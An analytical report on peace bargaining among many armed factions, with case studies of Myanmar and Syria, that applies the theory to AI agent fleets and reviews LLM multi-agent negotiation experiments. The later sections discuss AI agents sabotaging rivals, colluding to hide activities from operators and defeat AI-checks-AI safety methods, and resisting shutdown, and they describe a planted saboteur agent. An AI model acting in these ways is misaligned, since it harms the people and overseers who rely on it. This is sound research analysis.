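Cunningham advises mediators to include all the veto players and no one else. If one is missing, the war goes on, and each extra delegation can delay the talks. Burundi's mediators made both mistakes. They had nineteen signatories, but the two main rebel armies were not among them. Even if each of nineteen delegations independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a draft, all of them would accept it only 38 per cent of the time. In practice, mediators do not need the consent of every small party, and much of the delay comes from acting as if they do.

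Others would include everyone. The War Prevention Initiative argues that people who would otherwise be excluded then join the process instead of returning to fighting, and that inclusive talks need not take longer to stop the killing. This seems right for unarmed groups, which can make a settlement more legitimate but cannot wreck it. Groups that other governments have outlawed are harder to include. *Who Gets a Seat at the Table* (Lanz, 2011) describes disputes over talking to Hamas and the Taliban, and mediators' uncertainty about whether people indicted by the International Criminal Court could take part. A 2010 US Supreme Court ruling also left mediators unsure what contact with listed terrorist organisations American law still allowed.

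A government or mediator can instead sign an agreement with the groups that are willing and leave the others for later. This stops some of the fighting sooner, and Nilsson's results give the approach some support. Cook and Ng, in *Stop demanding a total ceasefire first in Myanmar*, criticise Myanmar's neighbours for all-or-nothing thinking. However, the groups willing to sign may be the ones that matter least.

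The remaining approach is to reduce the number of factions before or during the bargaining. Factions can merge into a common delegation, as Tajikistan's opposition did. The government can also buy off their commanders, as in Driscoll's model, or defeat them. A government can reduce the number of factions more easily than a mediator, who has no army and would lose the other parties' trust by helping to defeat one of them.

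The best-known figures on outside peacemaking, cited earlier, are little help in choosing. UN peacebuilding missions succeeded in 10 of 16 two-party wars but in only 3 of 11 multiparty wars. Cunningham calculated this on the Oxford University Politics Blog by splitting 27 missions, which Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis had evaluated in a 2006 book, into those in two-party wars and those in multiparty wars.

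The difference is large but rests on very few cases. If four more missions in multiparty wars had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost equal. A few doubtful classifications could also change the comparison. One researcher might call the UN mission in Cambodia a success because the election took place, while another might call it a failure because Hun Sen later took power by force. The figures are evidence that multiparty wars are harder to settle, but they don't record which approach each mission followed, so they cannot show whether inviting factions more selectively would have helped.

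### Myanmar: signing with the willing

Myanmar's government has fought armed groups from the country's ethnic minorities since soon after independence in 1948. After almost four years of negotiation, President Thein Sein signed the Nationwide Ceasefire Agreement with eight armed groups on 15 October 2015, shortly before a general election.

The main dispute had been over who could sign. Euro-Burma Office's *The Last Hurdle to Signing the N.C.A* compares the government's list with that of the UNFC, an alliance of ethnic armed groups. The government would accept 15 groups and the alliance wanted 17, but only 11 were on both lists. The government's list left out six groups that the alliance wanted. Three were small, and the other three, the Arakan Army, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA) and the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA), were then fighting the government's troops.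 The government's list also had four groups missing from the alliance's, including the United Wa State Army, the largest and best equipped of all.

The government went ahead without an agreed list. Mizzima, a Myanmar news organisation, reported that seven of the 15 invited groups declined because of the dispute over inclusion and because they distrusted the government and the military. They included the United Wa State Army and the Kachin Independence Army. Of the eight that signed, only the Karen National Union (KNU) and the Restoration Council of Shan State had large forces and much territory, according to MoeMaKa's *Myanmar Spring Chronicle* (2025).

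Most of the signatories therefore had no veto to give up, but Brookings' *Peace, alliance, and inclusivity* says that the agreement brought more than half of the conflict-affected areas under ceasefire and committed the signatories to a political dialogue. Two more groups signed in 2018, under the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi's party. Neither had a large army, and the Kachin and the three excluded groups remained outside the agreement.

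In February 2021 the military, under Min Aung Hlaing, overthrew that government, and protests against the coup turned into a nationwide war. The table shows what some of the groups had done by late 2026. Most of the details come from the Burmese broadcaster DVB's report *Myanmar regime invitation to 'peace talks' rejected by CNF and ABSDF* (2026) and from the Bangladeshi news agency UNB.

| Group | In 2015 | After the coup |
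|---|---|---|
| Karen National Union (KNU) | Signed | Calls the ceasefire void and refuses separate talks |
| Chin National Front (CNF) | Signed | Calls the ceasefire void; rejected an invitation to talks in October 2026 |
| New Mon State Party | Stayed out, then signed in 2018 | Keeps the ceasefire; a faction left in 2024 to join the resistance |
| Shan State Progressive Party | Declined | Attended the military's ceasefire anniversary in October 2026 |
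| Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO) | Declined | Fighting; open only to talks that include everyone |
| MNDAA and TNLA | Excluded | Attacked in October 2023, then agreed to ceasefires through China |
| Arakan Army | Excluded | Joined the same offensive and still fighting in 2026 |

The three excluded groups became some of the military's most dangerous opponents. As the Three Brotherhood Alliance, they launched an offensive in October 2023 that did much to turn the war against the military for a time. But they did not wreck the ceasefire agreement, so the case doesn't support the warning that excluded factions do so. Five of the ten signatories, including the KNU, say that the coup made the agreement void, and the coup came more than two years before the offensive. The military ended a ceasefire that its own representatives had signed, which makes it an inside spoiler in Stedman's terms.

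The case is also awkward for Cunningham's advice to include only the veto players. A mediator trying to identify them in 2015 might reasonably have left out the Arakan Army, which was young and had little territory of its own. By 2026 no settlement in the west of the country could have ignored it. Following the advice requires forecasting who will be strong in ten years, and the coup changed those forecasts more than any excluded group could have.

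Inviting everyone was hardly possible either, because the military refused to sign with the three groups. The alliance that insisted on including them did not give way, and its members got neither the ceasefire nor the dialogue.

### Divide and rule

Since the coup, the military has given up on a single agreement. *Bilateral Ceasefires* (2026), by the research institute ISP-Myanmar, found that by March 2026 the military had moved to separate ceasefires with selected groups, with little political content. China's pressure mattered most in producing them. According to UNB, Beijing at first backed the 2023 offensive, partly because of criminal networks along its border, then withdrew its support and pressed the groups to stop. China comes close to holding a veto because it could start an offensive and stop two thirds of it.

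These separate deals free troops for other fronts, as in the earlier example of a government that settles with one rebel group and then attacks the next. By 2025 the military had regained many of the areas it had lost, according to International IDEA's *Myanmar's Fragmented Future* (2026). ACLED (2026), which records armed conflicts, reports that the military announced a plan in April 2026 for 100 days of peace talks, but also opened new operations in Chin, Kachin, Kayin and Rakhine states in the first half of the year. Groups in all four states were still fighting the military. ACLED thinks decisive victories are unlikely and expects the ceasefires to split the resistance and cause new kinds of violence.

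Areas under a ceasefire also remain unstable. In Shan State, where much of the 2023 offensive took place, Crisis Group's *Fractured Heartland* (2025) found that China had reduced the fighting but entrenched the state's fragmentation. Armed groups from other ethnic minorities now hold mostly Shan areas, and Shan resentment of them could lead to more wars.

The resistance has responded by trying to bargain as a single bloc. In March 2026 six groups formed a joint council: the National Unity Government (a rival government formed by opponents of the coup), a committee of elected members of parliament, the KIO, the KNU, the CNF and the Karenni National Progressive Party. Its members refuse separate talks. Burma News International's *Ethnic Armed Groups in Myanmar Reject Junta Peace Overtures, Vow Coalition Unity* reports that the military sent representatives to Aizawl in India to approach the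 CNF, which turned them down.

The earlier example of a prize of 100 shows why this is sensible but hard to keep up. A united rebel side would want at least 45, which the larger and smaller groups could split 27 to 18. The government could instead offer the larger group 30 to sign alone, more than its share of the joint deal, and then settle with the isolated smaller group for a little over 5, giving up about 35 in total. Every member of the council would gain if all refused such offers, but each might be tempted to accept one.

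So far the members seem to have refused, perhaps because they don't believe the offers. According to DVB, the CNF's spokesman told Radio Free Asia that he found it hard to believe the government was serious about peace while its air force bombed civilians in Chin State every day. The council's demands also go well beyond money and posts. It wants the armed forces out of politics for good and the 2008 constitution abolished, and it is hard to see what the military's commanders could accept in return.

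The military, the Arakan Army, the KIO and the KNU could probably each block a settlement in Myanmar. The MNDAA, the TNLA and the United Wa State Army could too if they chose to fight. The many People's Defence Forces, militias formed after the coup, are harder to classify because most are too small or too dependent on others to last alone. Sindre, in *The political integration of armed groups in a changing global security landscape*, names Myanmar as a place where the number and diversity of armed groups make it extremely difficult to bring them all into the same negotiations.

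Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026 after an election dominated by an army-backed party. In November he told parliament that he would hold a peace conference in February and wanted to end the fighting within his five-year term. State media then gave the date as February 2028, according to *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026). The same article puts the death toll above 100,000. Daily Tribune's *ASEAN keeps Myanmar talks amid junta's civil war as peace plan falters* (2026) cites a UN estimate of 3.7 million displaced people.

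### Syria: one army from many

Cunningham also discussed Syria in the post in which he divided up the UN missions, when the Syrian war was about three years old. He correctly expected the war to continue for many years and efforts at a political settlement to fail. The war between Bashar al-Assad's government and the rebels lasted more than thirteen years and ended without an agreement among the veto players. One of them, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that had governed part of the north-west, won by capturing Damascus in December 2024.

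Sindre compares rebel victories with negotiated settlements. Victors are freer to build a state around their own organisation, as the RPF did in Rwanda. But rebels who win quickly, with foreign backing and a weak organisation, may end up divided and unable to control the country, as happened in Congo in 1997 and in Libya in 2011. HTS had experience of governing but ruled only a small part of Syria before its final advance. It faced allied rebel factions with their own commanders, armed groups among the Druze minority in the south, soldiers of the fallen government, and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led army that held the north-east.

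In January 2025 the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president, and the rebel factions announced that they would dissolve into a new national army. Many commanders kept their own men as units of that army, much as Driscoll's warlords did, and the new government could not control all of these soldiers. In March, armed supporters of the old government attacked security forces on the coast, and government forces and their allies responded by killing large numbers of Alawites, the minority to which Assad belongs. A UN commission put the dead at about 1,400, mostly civilians. In July fighting broke out in the mainly Druze province of Suwayda, and Israel bombed government forces there.

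Of these groups, the SDF had the strongest claim to a veto. It had its own aims, mainly self-government and rights for the Kurds. It also had a working command and, for years, the support of the United States, its partner against Islamic State. On 10 March 2025 its commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with al-Sharaa to integrate the region's military and civilian institutions into the state. In return the agreement guaranteed Kurdish rights, according to KurdPress' *Turkey and Syria Seek to Redefine Power in Northern and Eastern Syria*.

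The two sides then disagreed for months about how to carry it out. Government forces took control of the SDF's region, and on 29 January 2026 the sides reached a new deal with American mediation. According to Shafaq News' *Abdi backs Syrian call for Israeli withdrawal*, both sides would pull back from the front lines, Interior Ministry forces would enter the cities of al-Hasakah and Qamishli, and the SDF would supply three brigades for a new division, plus one for the town of Kobani. On 25 August Abdi dissolved the SDF "as an independent military force", in words quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

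The SDF, like Burundi's FNL, could gain only so much by holding out. Once the government had foreign recognition and could move troops to the north-east, waiting made the SDF's position worse. It is hard to say how much better its terms would have been in 2025, because the first agreement left the form of integration open.

Damascus reduced the number of factions by absorbing its allies, taking the SDF's territory by force and then giving posts to the SDF's leaders. The Kurdish commander Sipan Hamo became a deputy defence minister in March, and Abdi became an adviser to the president in August. KurdPress' *Turkey calls for accelerating the process of integrating the Syrian Democratic Forces* (2026) reports that by October about 6,000 former SDF fighters had joined four brigades based in Hasakah, Qamishli, Derik and Kobani. The SDF had once claimed to have tens of thousands of fighters.

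The new arrangement leaves some people out. The Women's Protection Units (YPJ), the SDF's all-female force, said in November that the Interior Ministry would take 800 of its fighters. VOA's *All-female Kurdish force in Syria to join Interior Ministry* reports that the YPJ had submitted nearly 1,500 other names and received no reply, and that the government had not confirmed the 800. Around the same time, the main Kurdish party, the Democratic Union Party (PYD), again asked for Kurdish rights in the constitution and more local control of the armed forces. Damascus had agreed to three hours a week of teaching in Kurdish.

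Accounts of how well the integration is going depend heavily on who gives them. In September a Syrian official said it was close to completion in Arab News' *Integration process following SDF dissolution is moving toward completion* (2026). At the start of December Abdi was also optimistic, saying that all former SDF members would join the army, but he now works for the president. Turkey, which regards the SDF as an offshoot of the Kurdish rebels it has fought at home, told the Security Council in November that progress was far below its expectations. The UN has warned of possible conflict between Arabs and Kurds in Hasakah province.

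Fewer people can block a settlement in the north-east now than in 2024, but Turkey still can, because it could invade, as it has before. Turkey objects to the part of the deal that most reassures the Kurds. KurdPress' *Agreement has been reached for all SDF forces* (2026) says that Kurdish fighters will serve in their own brigades under the army's command. As long as those brigades hold together in their home towns, Damascus would find it risky to break its promises on language and local government, and the Kurds can wait for the constitution. Turkey wants Damascus to actually command these fighters, and says that a change of name and uniform is not enough. If Damascus broke up the brigades to satisfy Turkey, the Kurds would be in the position Walter described, disarmed and dependent on the other side's promises.

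## Would independent AI agents bargain like armed factions?

Fearon's bargaining model can apply to parties that aren't human. It assumes that the parties have conflicting aims, can fight at some loss to themselves, and are unsure of each other's strength or promises. Companies that put thousands of AI agents to work on the same networks and markets may create all of these conditions. Whether the agents would then behave like the factions in Burundi or Myanmar depends on how similar their situations are.

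### Who has made the comparison

Writers on AI have drawn heavily on the theory of war between two parties but very little on the study of civil war. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says, citing Fearon, that civil war or repression may be the only recourse when ruling elites cannot trust their challengers' promises. Civil war serves there as an example of the commitment problem, and the passage does not describe AI agents as factions.

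Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) discuss conflict between AGIs, AI systems with broadly human abilities, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay in the same series, Clifton adds miscoordination to Fearon's private information and commitment problems. Two agents that have no private information and can keep their promises can still commit to incompatible demands. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of analysis to large groups of agents.

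The closest application of the civil-war literature to AI is the philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He imagines AI systems and humans fighting a civil war as two ethnic groups in one country might, perhaps as a guerrilla war in a weak state. He allows that the AIs may coordinate poorly with one another but treats them as one side. He expects his analysis to apply equally to a single powerful system, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, because he thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. Cunningham would object that the number of players is part of the structure of the game.

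The newest work also mostly deals with pairs. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lets only two agents interact at a time, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models by Fearon and Powell to two states competing for powerful AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) discusses civil wars, but as wars among humans that might make AI more dangerous. Nobody seems to have applied the theory of veto players, or Stedman's account of spoilers, to AI agents. Some researchers have begun testing related questions on actual agents. For example, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) adds a third player to a security game, and *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) hides saboteurs among agents that are trying to agree.

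### Could an AI agent hold a veto?

Cunningham's conditions for a veto are separate aims, cohesion and the ability to fight on alone.

Different owners usually give their agents different aims. Two rival shipping companies may use copies of the same model that reason in much the same way, but the copies count as two parties if each works for its own company, because they pursue different outcomes. Agents working for the same company count as one party, even if they run on very different models. Hammond and colleagues point out that making every agent faithful to its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

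Training can also make an agent's aims harder to reconcile with others' aims. Clifton warns that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, they may select for spite, since an agent can improve its relative score by harming a rival. In the earlier two-sided example, each side accepted any share above 45 of the 100 units. If one side also counted each unit its opponent received as a loss of half a unit, it would refuse any share up to about 48. The bargaining range would shrink from 10 units to less than 7.

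A fleet of AI agents could be much more or much less cohesive than a rebel army. An owner who runs ten thousand copies of one agent has a force with near-perfect discipline until, for example, customers rewrite their instructions, a rival tampers with the copies, or an update changes how they behave. Rebel movements usually take months to fragment, while a fleet of agents could do so in an afternoon. Separate agents could also start acting as one. Hammond and colleagues compare groups of agents to termites, which build a mound together although it would be odd to say that any one termite aims to build one. They admit that this is speculative for AI, but if it happened, an observer who counted organisations would miss a party that nobody had set up.

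AI agents are most likely to fail the condition that they can keep fighting alone, because they need computers, electricity and the consent of whoever supplies them. If an owner can switch its agents off, the owner decides whether the fight continues and therefore holds the veto. Similarly, some of the RCD's power in the Congo may have belonged to Rwanda. Goldstein considers more independent systems, which he suggests could pool money in cryptocurrencies and punish uncooperative AIs with cyberattacks. He suggests they might also resist being switched off, because they could not pursue their aims once off.

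Owners also have courts, which the parties to a civil war usually lack or are fighting to control. A company whose agents wreck a competitor's work can expect a lawsuit. For ordinary companies in one country, this is probably the best reason to doubt the analogy. It is weaker if the owners are in different countries or nobody can prove whose agent did the damage. Hammond and colleagues also say the law on agents' contracts and on liability for the harm agents cause is underdeveloped.

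### Five fleets on one network

In an invented example, five companies each run a fleet of agents on a shared network that can complete 100 jobs a minute, 20 for each fleet. Any fleet can sabotage the others, for instance by flooding the queue with false requests. Sabotage gains a fleet 4 extra jobs a minute but reduces the output of each of the other four by 3, so each saboteur lowers the network's total by 8. When all five do it, each completes only 12 jobs a minute (20 plus 4, less 3 for each of its four rivals).

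All five fleets want more jobs for their own owners, so they have separate aims. They differ in the other two conditions.

| Fleet | Cohesion | If the network's operator cuts off its machines | Veto player? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | One controller | Fights on from the bank's own computers | Yes |
| Haulier | One controller | Fights on from the haulier's own computers | Yes |
| Trading firm | One controller | Moves to other suppliers within an hour | Yes |
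| Insurer | One controller | Stops, because it has no other machines | No |
| Online marketplace | Thousands of customers alter their own agents | Many agents carry on from elsewhere | No |

The marketplace resembles the Mai-Mai militias because its agents can go on causing damage, but nobody can sign an agreement on behalf of them all. The insurer's place in the table depends on whether the operator would cut off its largest customer, which it might hesitate to do. If it never would, the insurer has a veto too.

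Suppose the fleets can see who breaks an agreement and would go back to sabotage if a member cheated. If all five sign, each completes 20 jobs a minute. If four sign, they complete 17 each and the outsider completes 24. If three sign, they complete 14 each, still better than 12, and the outsiders complete 21 each. If only two sign, they complete 11 each, so an agreement needs at least three signatories.

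A fleet in a three-member agreement would not leave, because the agreement would collapse and the fleet's output would fall from 14 to 12. A fleet in a four-member agreement could raise its output from 17 to 21 by leaving, because the other three would continue the agreement. If each fleet is free to choose, the agreement will therefore tend to have three members. This is close to Driscoll's partial incorporation, although here the outsiders do better than the members.

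Jobs are also easy to divide. If the fleets were instead arguing over one rule for everyone, such as how long the network keeps records of each agent's actions, Gallop's result would apply, and there might be no rule that all five preferred to fighting.

### Judging strength

Goldstein thinks AI strength is unusually hard to judge because test scores do not translate into odds of winning a conflict, AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new settings, and there are no earlier wars with AIs to learn from. He is writing about humans and AIs misjudging each other, but the bank's agents would have similar trouble judging the trading firm's. A fleet of agents can also double in size as soon as its owner rents more machines, while an army has to recruit and train.

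More intelligent agents would not necessarily solve this. Hammond and colleagues explain that bargaining under uncertainty is a gamble, because a larger demand brings more if accepted but is more likely to be refused. A more intelligent agent may gamble better, but it still has a reason to hide what it knows.

However, AI agents might be able to prove their strength in ways that rebels cannot. Suppose the haulier's advantage is a flaw it has found in the bank's software, which the bank will repair if the haulier reveals it. Clifton describes how two agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the facts needed for a deal. The copies might report that the haulier would win 60 per cent of the time without revealing the flaw, and the two fleets could settle the dispute with a lottery at those odds.

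Sometimes agents would reveal their strength without any such scheme. If fleets can prove how strong they are, the strongest gains by doing so. The others will then assume that any fleet still silent is weaker, so the next strongest also gains by proving its strength, and so on until only the weakest has no reason to. This can fail if a fleet cannot prove its strength without exposing a weakness.

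Clifton also cautions that the only way to learn how willing a complex system is to fight might be to run costly simulations of it, and that it may be hard to verify what the other side discloses. With five fleets, each would have to inspect four others, which makes 20 inspections compared with two for a pair. A single inspector could reduce the number to five, but every fleet would have to trust that inspector.

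### Holding out

The owners could stop fleets from staying outside by declaring that the agreement takes effect only if all five sign. Any refusal would then leave everyone at 12 jobs a minute. But this gives every fleet the bargaining power that Cunningham ascribes to the last signatory. If one fleet announces that it will sign only for 30 jobs a minute, the others would still get 17.5 each, so they should accept. If two fleets demand 30, the other three would get about 13 each, which is better than 12. If three demand it, the remaining two would get only 5 each, so they would refuse and the sabotage would continue.

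Rebel leaders make demands like this too, but they can usually back down. An owner could give its agent a negotiating program that rejects anything below 30 and can't be changed afterwards. Clifton and others worry about a commitment race, in which each agent hurries to bind itself before its rivals do. In the example, a fleet might think each of its four rivals has a one-in-four chance of making the same demand. It would then expect about 25 jobs a minute if it committed to 30, and about 17 if it did not. All five fleets can work this out, and if all five commit, they stay at 12.

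Believable promises do not solve this problem, because every fleet believes the others too late. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might even close its communication channels for a while so that a rival gains nothing by committing first, though the rival may do the same.

On the other hand, AI agents could make their demands conditional. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other agent's program would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. More peaceful programs could have all the fleets drop their demands if these are incompatible and use a second procedure, such as equal shares, which would give each fleet 20 in the five-fleet example. This works only if the fleets adopt the second procedure before their demands become final.

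DiGiovanni does not assume that agents will correctly anticipate each other's commitments, so his model is more realistic about this danger than many others. But the advantage of signing last grows with the number of parties, which a two-agent model cannot show.

### Keeping promises

Goldstein expects that sudden gains in AI ability will make promises hard to trust. Suppose the five fleets have an agreement, and the trading firm is about to install a new model that can block all sabotage by the others. In a free-for-all it would then complete 24 jobs a minute, so it would no longer have a reason to keep an agreement that gives it 20. The other four can foresee this and may attack before the update. They could ask the firm not to install the model, but Goldstein points out that an agreement about self-improvement is also an agreement about who will be stronger later, which makes compromise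 difficult.

A simpler problem is that the agent that made a promise may not be the one that has to keep it, since its owner can replace it. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to inspire little trust by default, partly because their owners can run them from a distance and create or destroy them easily.

The hopeful argument is that agents could bind themselves more firmly than people can. An agent can let others read its code, and it could credibly commit to erasing a secret after using it, whereas people cannot forget at will. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which several AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The five fleets could build such an agent to run the network's queue, and it would do the job of Walter's outside guarantor even though the fleets had made it themselves.

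Clifton doubts that this would come in time. An agent may be able to cause serious damage well before it can design a trustworthy successor or understand a rival's inner workings. Building a more transparent agent could also take long enough for competitors to gain an advantage, so each fleet might put it off.

The ability to make binding promises also makes threats more believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can guarantee that victims who pay will get their data back. Clifton adds that a partial improvement in credibility might be worse than none, because it could encourage agents to make threats that they sometimes carry out. A commitment that nobody can revoke will also be carried out if it is triggered by mistake. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated,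 and there would have been little chance to stop it once it was triggered.

### Copies, splits and mergers

AI agents could split much more easily than the movements in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*. A rebel commander who breaks away takes some fighters and weakens the parent group, whereas copying an agent duplicates all its skills and leaves the original intact. The only limit is the computing power available to run the copy. If a former employee of the haulier took a copy and ran it elsewhere, the other fleets might face a new opponent that knew the haulier's methods and had not signed any agreement.

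Copies may also find it easier to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. An agent facing a near-copy of itself could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but agents might act on it anyway. Many agents with different owners could be copies of the same model.

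Rebel groups seldom merge easily, partly because someone has to give up command. AI fleets could merge by training one model to reproduce the abilities of several others, or by combining the models directly. In the self-published book *The Many Kings Problem*, Song argues that different AI systems will remain divided because they disagree about what counts as evidence or legitimate authority, as well as about goals. Song concedes that merging could end this division, since it might take far fewer resources than defeating a rival, and that the concentration of AI development in a few organisations makes merging more feasible. A merger would remove a party from the negotiations only if the owners also agreed on what the merged agent should do.

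### What one excluded fleet can do

If the other four fleets leave the trading firm out of their agreement, it can keep sabotaging them indefinitely. It completes 24 jobs a minute and they complete 17 each. But it has no reason to destroy the agreement, because its rate would fall to 12 if they all started fighting again. The excluded rebels in Nilsson's data likewise kept fighting without necessarily bringing the signatories back to war.

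Suppose the signatories then punish the trading firm by blocking most of its jobs, which leaves it with 8 a minute. The firm was only a nuisance before, but now it is a spoiler, because it would gain by wrecking the agreement and returning to 12. If the signatories don't punish it, though, other members may be tempted to leave as well.

The insurer has fewer options because the operator can switch it off. Its best chance of wrecking an agreement might be to attack the bank and make it look like the haulier did it. Kempkey and colleagues, who write about AI in human wars, name attribution as one of the problems that arise when many different AI and human agents interact.

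Suppose that over 100 months the haulier would cheat in 10, and an excluded fleet would forge an attack by the haulier in 20. The bank retaliates if it thinks the haulier is probably guilty. If the bank can't check who is responsible, it does nothing, because only one in three apparent attacks by the haulier is genuine. Now suppose the network requires every agent to sign its actions with a secret key, and only 2 of the 20 forgeries get past the check. Of the 12 attacks with the haulier's signature, 10 are then genuine, so the bank retaliates every time and is wrong twice.

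Better identification therefore leads to fewer forgeries but makes each successful one more damaging. Attacks in Kydd and Walter's model likewise do more harm when the moderates seem able to prevent them. The keys are probably still worth having, because without them the haulier could cheat without facing retaliation.

Agents may also retaliate within seconds, before any person has looked at the evidence. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. The fleets could reduce this risk by agreeing to wait an hour before retaliating. A member that cheated for the whole hour would gain 240 jobs (4 a minute), but would lose 8 a minute once the others retaliated, which would cancel the gain in half an hour. A government whose citizens have just been bombed may find it much harder to wait than the fleets would.

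### Agreeing too readily

An agreement that suits the five fleets may not be good for anyone else. Besides ending the sabotage, they could agree to work slowly until customers paid more, or to hide their activities from the operator. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, and treat it as a separate danger from conflict. In the Tajik settlement, the commanders who stopped fighting similarly shared out jobs and state property at the public's expense.

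Simple programs may already have done something like this. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations, and by 9 per cent across all places with competition. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, possibly without the owners intending it. The smaller rise across all competitive places suggests that collusion, like a peace settlement, is harder with more parties.

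Collusion could also weaken methods for keeping AI safe. Several of these methods use one AI system to check or criticise another, and they work only if the two do not cooperate against the people relying on them.

Division among AI agents may therefore protect people outside the agreement. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, suggests that a world with several very powerful AIs tends to be safer for humans than a world with one. Song goes further and argues that humans may survive because AI factions would have to agree unanimously to act together against humans, and could never do so.

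Song's argument is weakest where it requires unanimity. Three of the five fleets are enough to make an agreement worthwhile, and in the earlier example of Driscoll's model three of six commanders could hold a capital. Some AI factions could likewise act against humans without the consent of all the others, unless those that disagreed were able and willing to stop them. Several rival AIs would protect people only if at least one had a veto and a reason to use it on their behalf.

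Measures against collusion can also make peace harder. The operator could require the fleets to let it read all their messages to each other, and could reword those messages to disrupt any hidden code, which Hammond and colleagues think may work. But the haulier would not want to reveal its secret flaw to the operator, and rewording a message might remove the proof that makes a promise believable. The fleets might then tell each other less and go back to guessing how strong their rivals are.

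## Experiments with groups of negotiating AI agents

The five fleets were an invented example, but since 2023 researchers have measured how often groups of real AI agents reach agreement. Nearly all of these agents run on language models, AI systems that read and write text, so a researcher can give each agent a role and secret instructions and let the group talk. The earliest experiments used models that are now long outdated, so the designs of those experiments deserve more attention than the models' scores.

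### Six parties and two vetoes

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise from negotiation classes. In one version, six parties discuss a coastal sports development: the company that wants to build it, the ministry that would help pay for it, an environmental group, a trade union, the neighbouring cities and the local governor. They have to settle five issues, such as the size of the grant, and there are 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total that works like a reservation value.

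A deal succeeds if it gives at least five of the six parties their minimum, and the company and the ministry must be among the five. Those two therefore hold vetoes, while a deal can leave out any one of the other four. In the standard game, 55 deals passed this test and 12 satisfied all six parties. After 24 turns, the company's agent made a final proposal, and the researchers checked it against each party's minimum. No party could turn down an acceptable final deal in the hope of a better one, so the game tests whether agents can find a settlement but leaves out most of what Cunningham means by holding out.

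When the researchers told all six agents to compromise, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, reached a successful deal in 81 per cent of games. Its predecessor GPT-3.5 did so in 20 per cent, and models from Meta, Mistral and Google in between 45 and 76 per cent. GPT-4's rate ranged from 15 to 81 per cent, depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for.

The researchers then made some of the GPT-4 agents greedy, or told one to sabotage the talks.

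| Behaviour of the agents | Successful deals |
|---|---|
| All compromise | 81% |
| One greedy party without a veto | 57% |
| Two greedy parties without vetoes | 65% |
| Greedy company, which has a veto and makes the final proposal | 27% |
| Saboteur that picks its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur told whom to target | 58% |

With only 20 games in each experiment, chance could easily explain the gap between 81 and 63 per cent, but it is very unlikely to explain the fall to 27. A greedy party with a veto did far more damage than a saboteur without one, as Cunningham's distinction between veto players and other participants would suggest. The saboteur's effect is also partly due to the rules, because with a saboteur present a deal had to satisfy all five of the other parties and could no longer leave one out.

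Abdelnabi and colleagues concluded that one agent's aims can change how the others behave. Agents often stayed with the majority when the saboteur proposed something odd, and some noted in their private reasoning that its proposals did not fit. The saboteur did better when its preferences matched those of the company and the ministry, because the three could then combine against its victim.

### Disarming among seven powers

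In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers fight over supply centres, places on the map that support armies and fleets, and the first to hold 18 wins. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring so that all seven could do well. Each year a power earns a point for every centre it holds beyond the number of military units it keeps. A power with five centres and five units earns nothing. If it disbands four units, it earns 4 points a year, but a neighbour may then take its centres. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and nobody wins outright.

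The powers sign no agreement and have no formal veto, but any of them can end the general disarmament by attacking. This is close to the problem Walter described, with seven parties instead of two. For a simplified board with at least six players, the researchers proved that early disarmament can be stable if the other players jointly retaliate against anyone who rearms. Disarming two years before the end can fail because too little time is left to punish an attacker.

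Six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, were tested in ten-year games in which one model played all seven powers. The games were scored by the players' combined welfare, since there was no deal to succeed or fail. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players who moved at random, but several other models did not. Agents also seized far fewer centres from one another than agents playing ordinary Diplomacy, where one player's gain is another's loss.

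The researchers tested whether this peace could survive a hostile player by adding one that behaved like the rest until the others had few units left or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for conquest, and later disarmed again to collect points. A single such player profited from the attack. When there were two, each gained less because they had to share what they took. The strategy resembles UNITA's in Angola.

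The victims kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after it had turned on them, and did not organise a joint defence. Mukobi and colleagues concluded that the models could cooperate but could not punish those who broke the peace. In their theory, such punishment keeps disarmament stable. They ran only five games per condition, and one game for each set of attackers, so the size of the attackers' gain is uncertain.

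### More parties or less room to agree

Abdelnabi and colleagues also removed parties from their game and counted how often GPT-4 agents found a deal that satisfied everyone who remained. The agents succeeded 90 per cent of the time with three parties, 81 per cent with four, 66 per cent with five and 33 per cent with six. If each party had the same independent chance of being satisfied, the rate would have fallen from 90 per cent with three parties to only 81 per cent with six.

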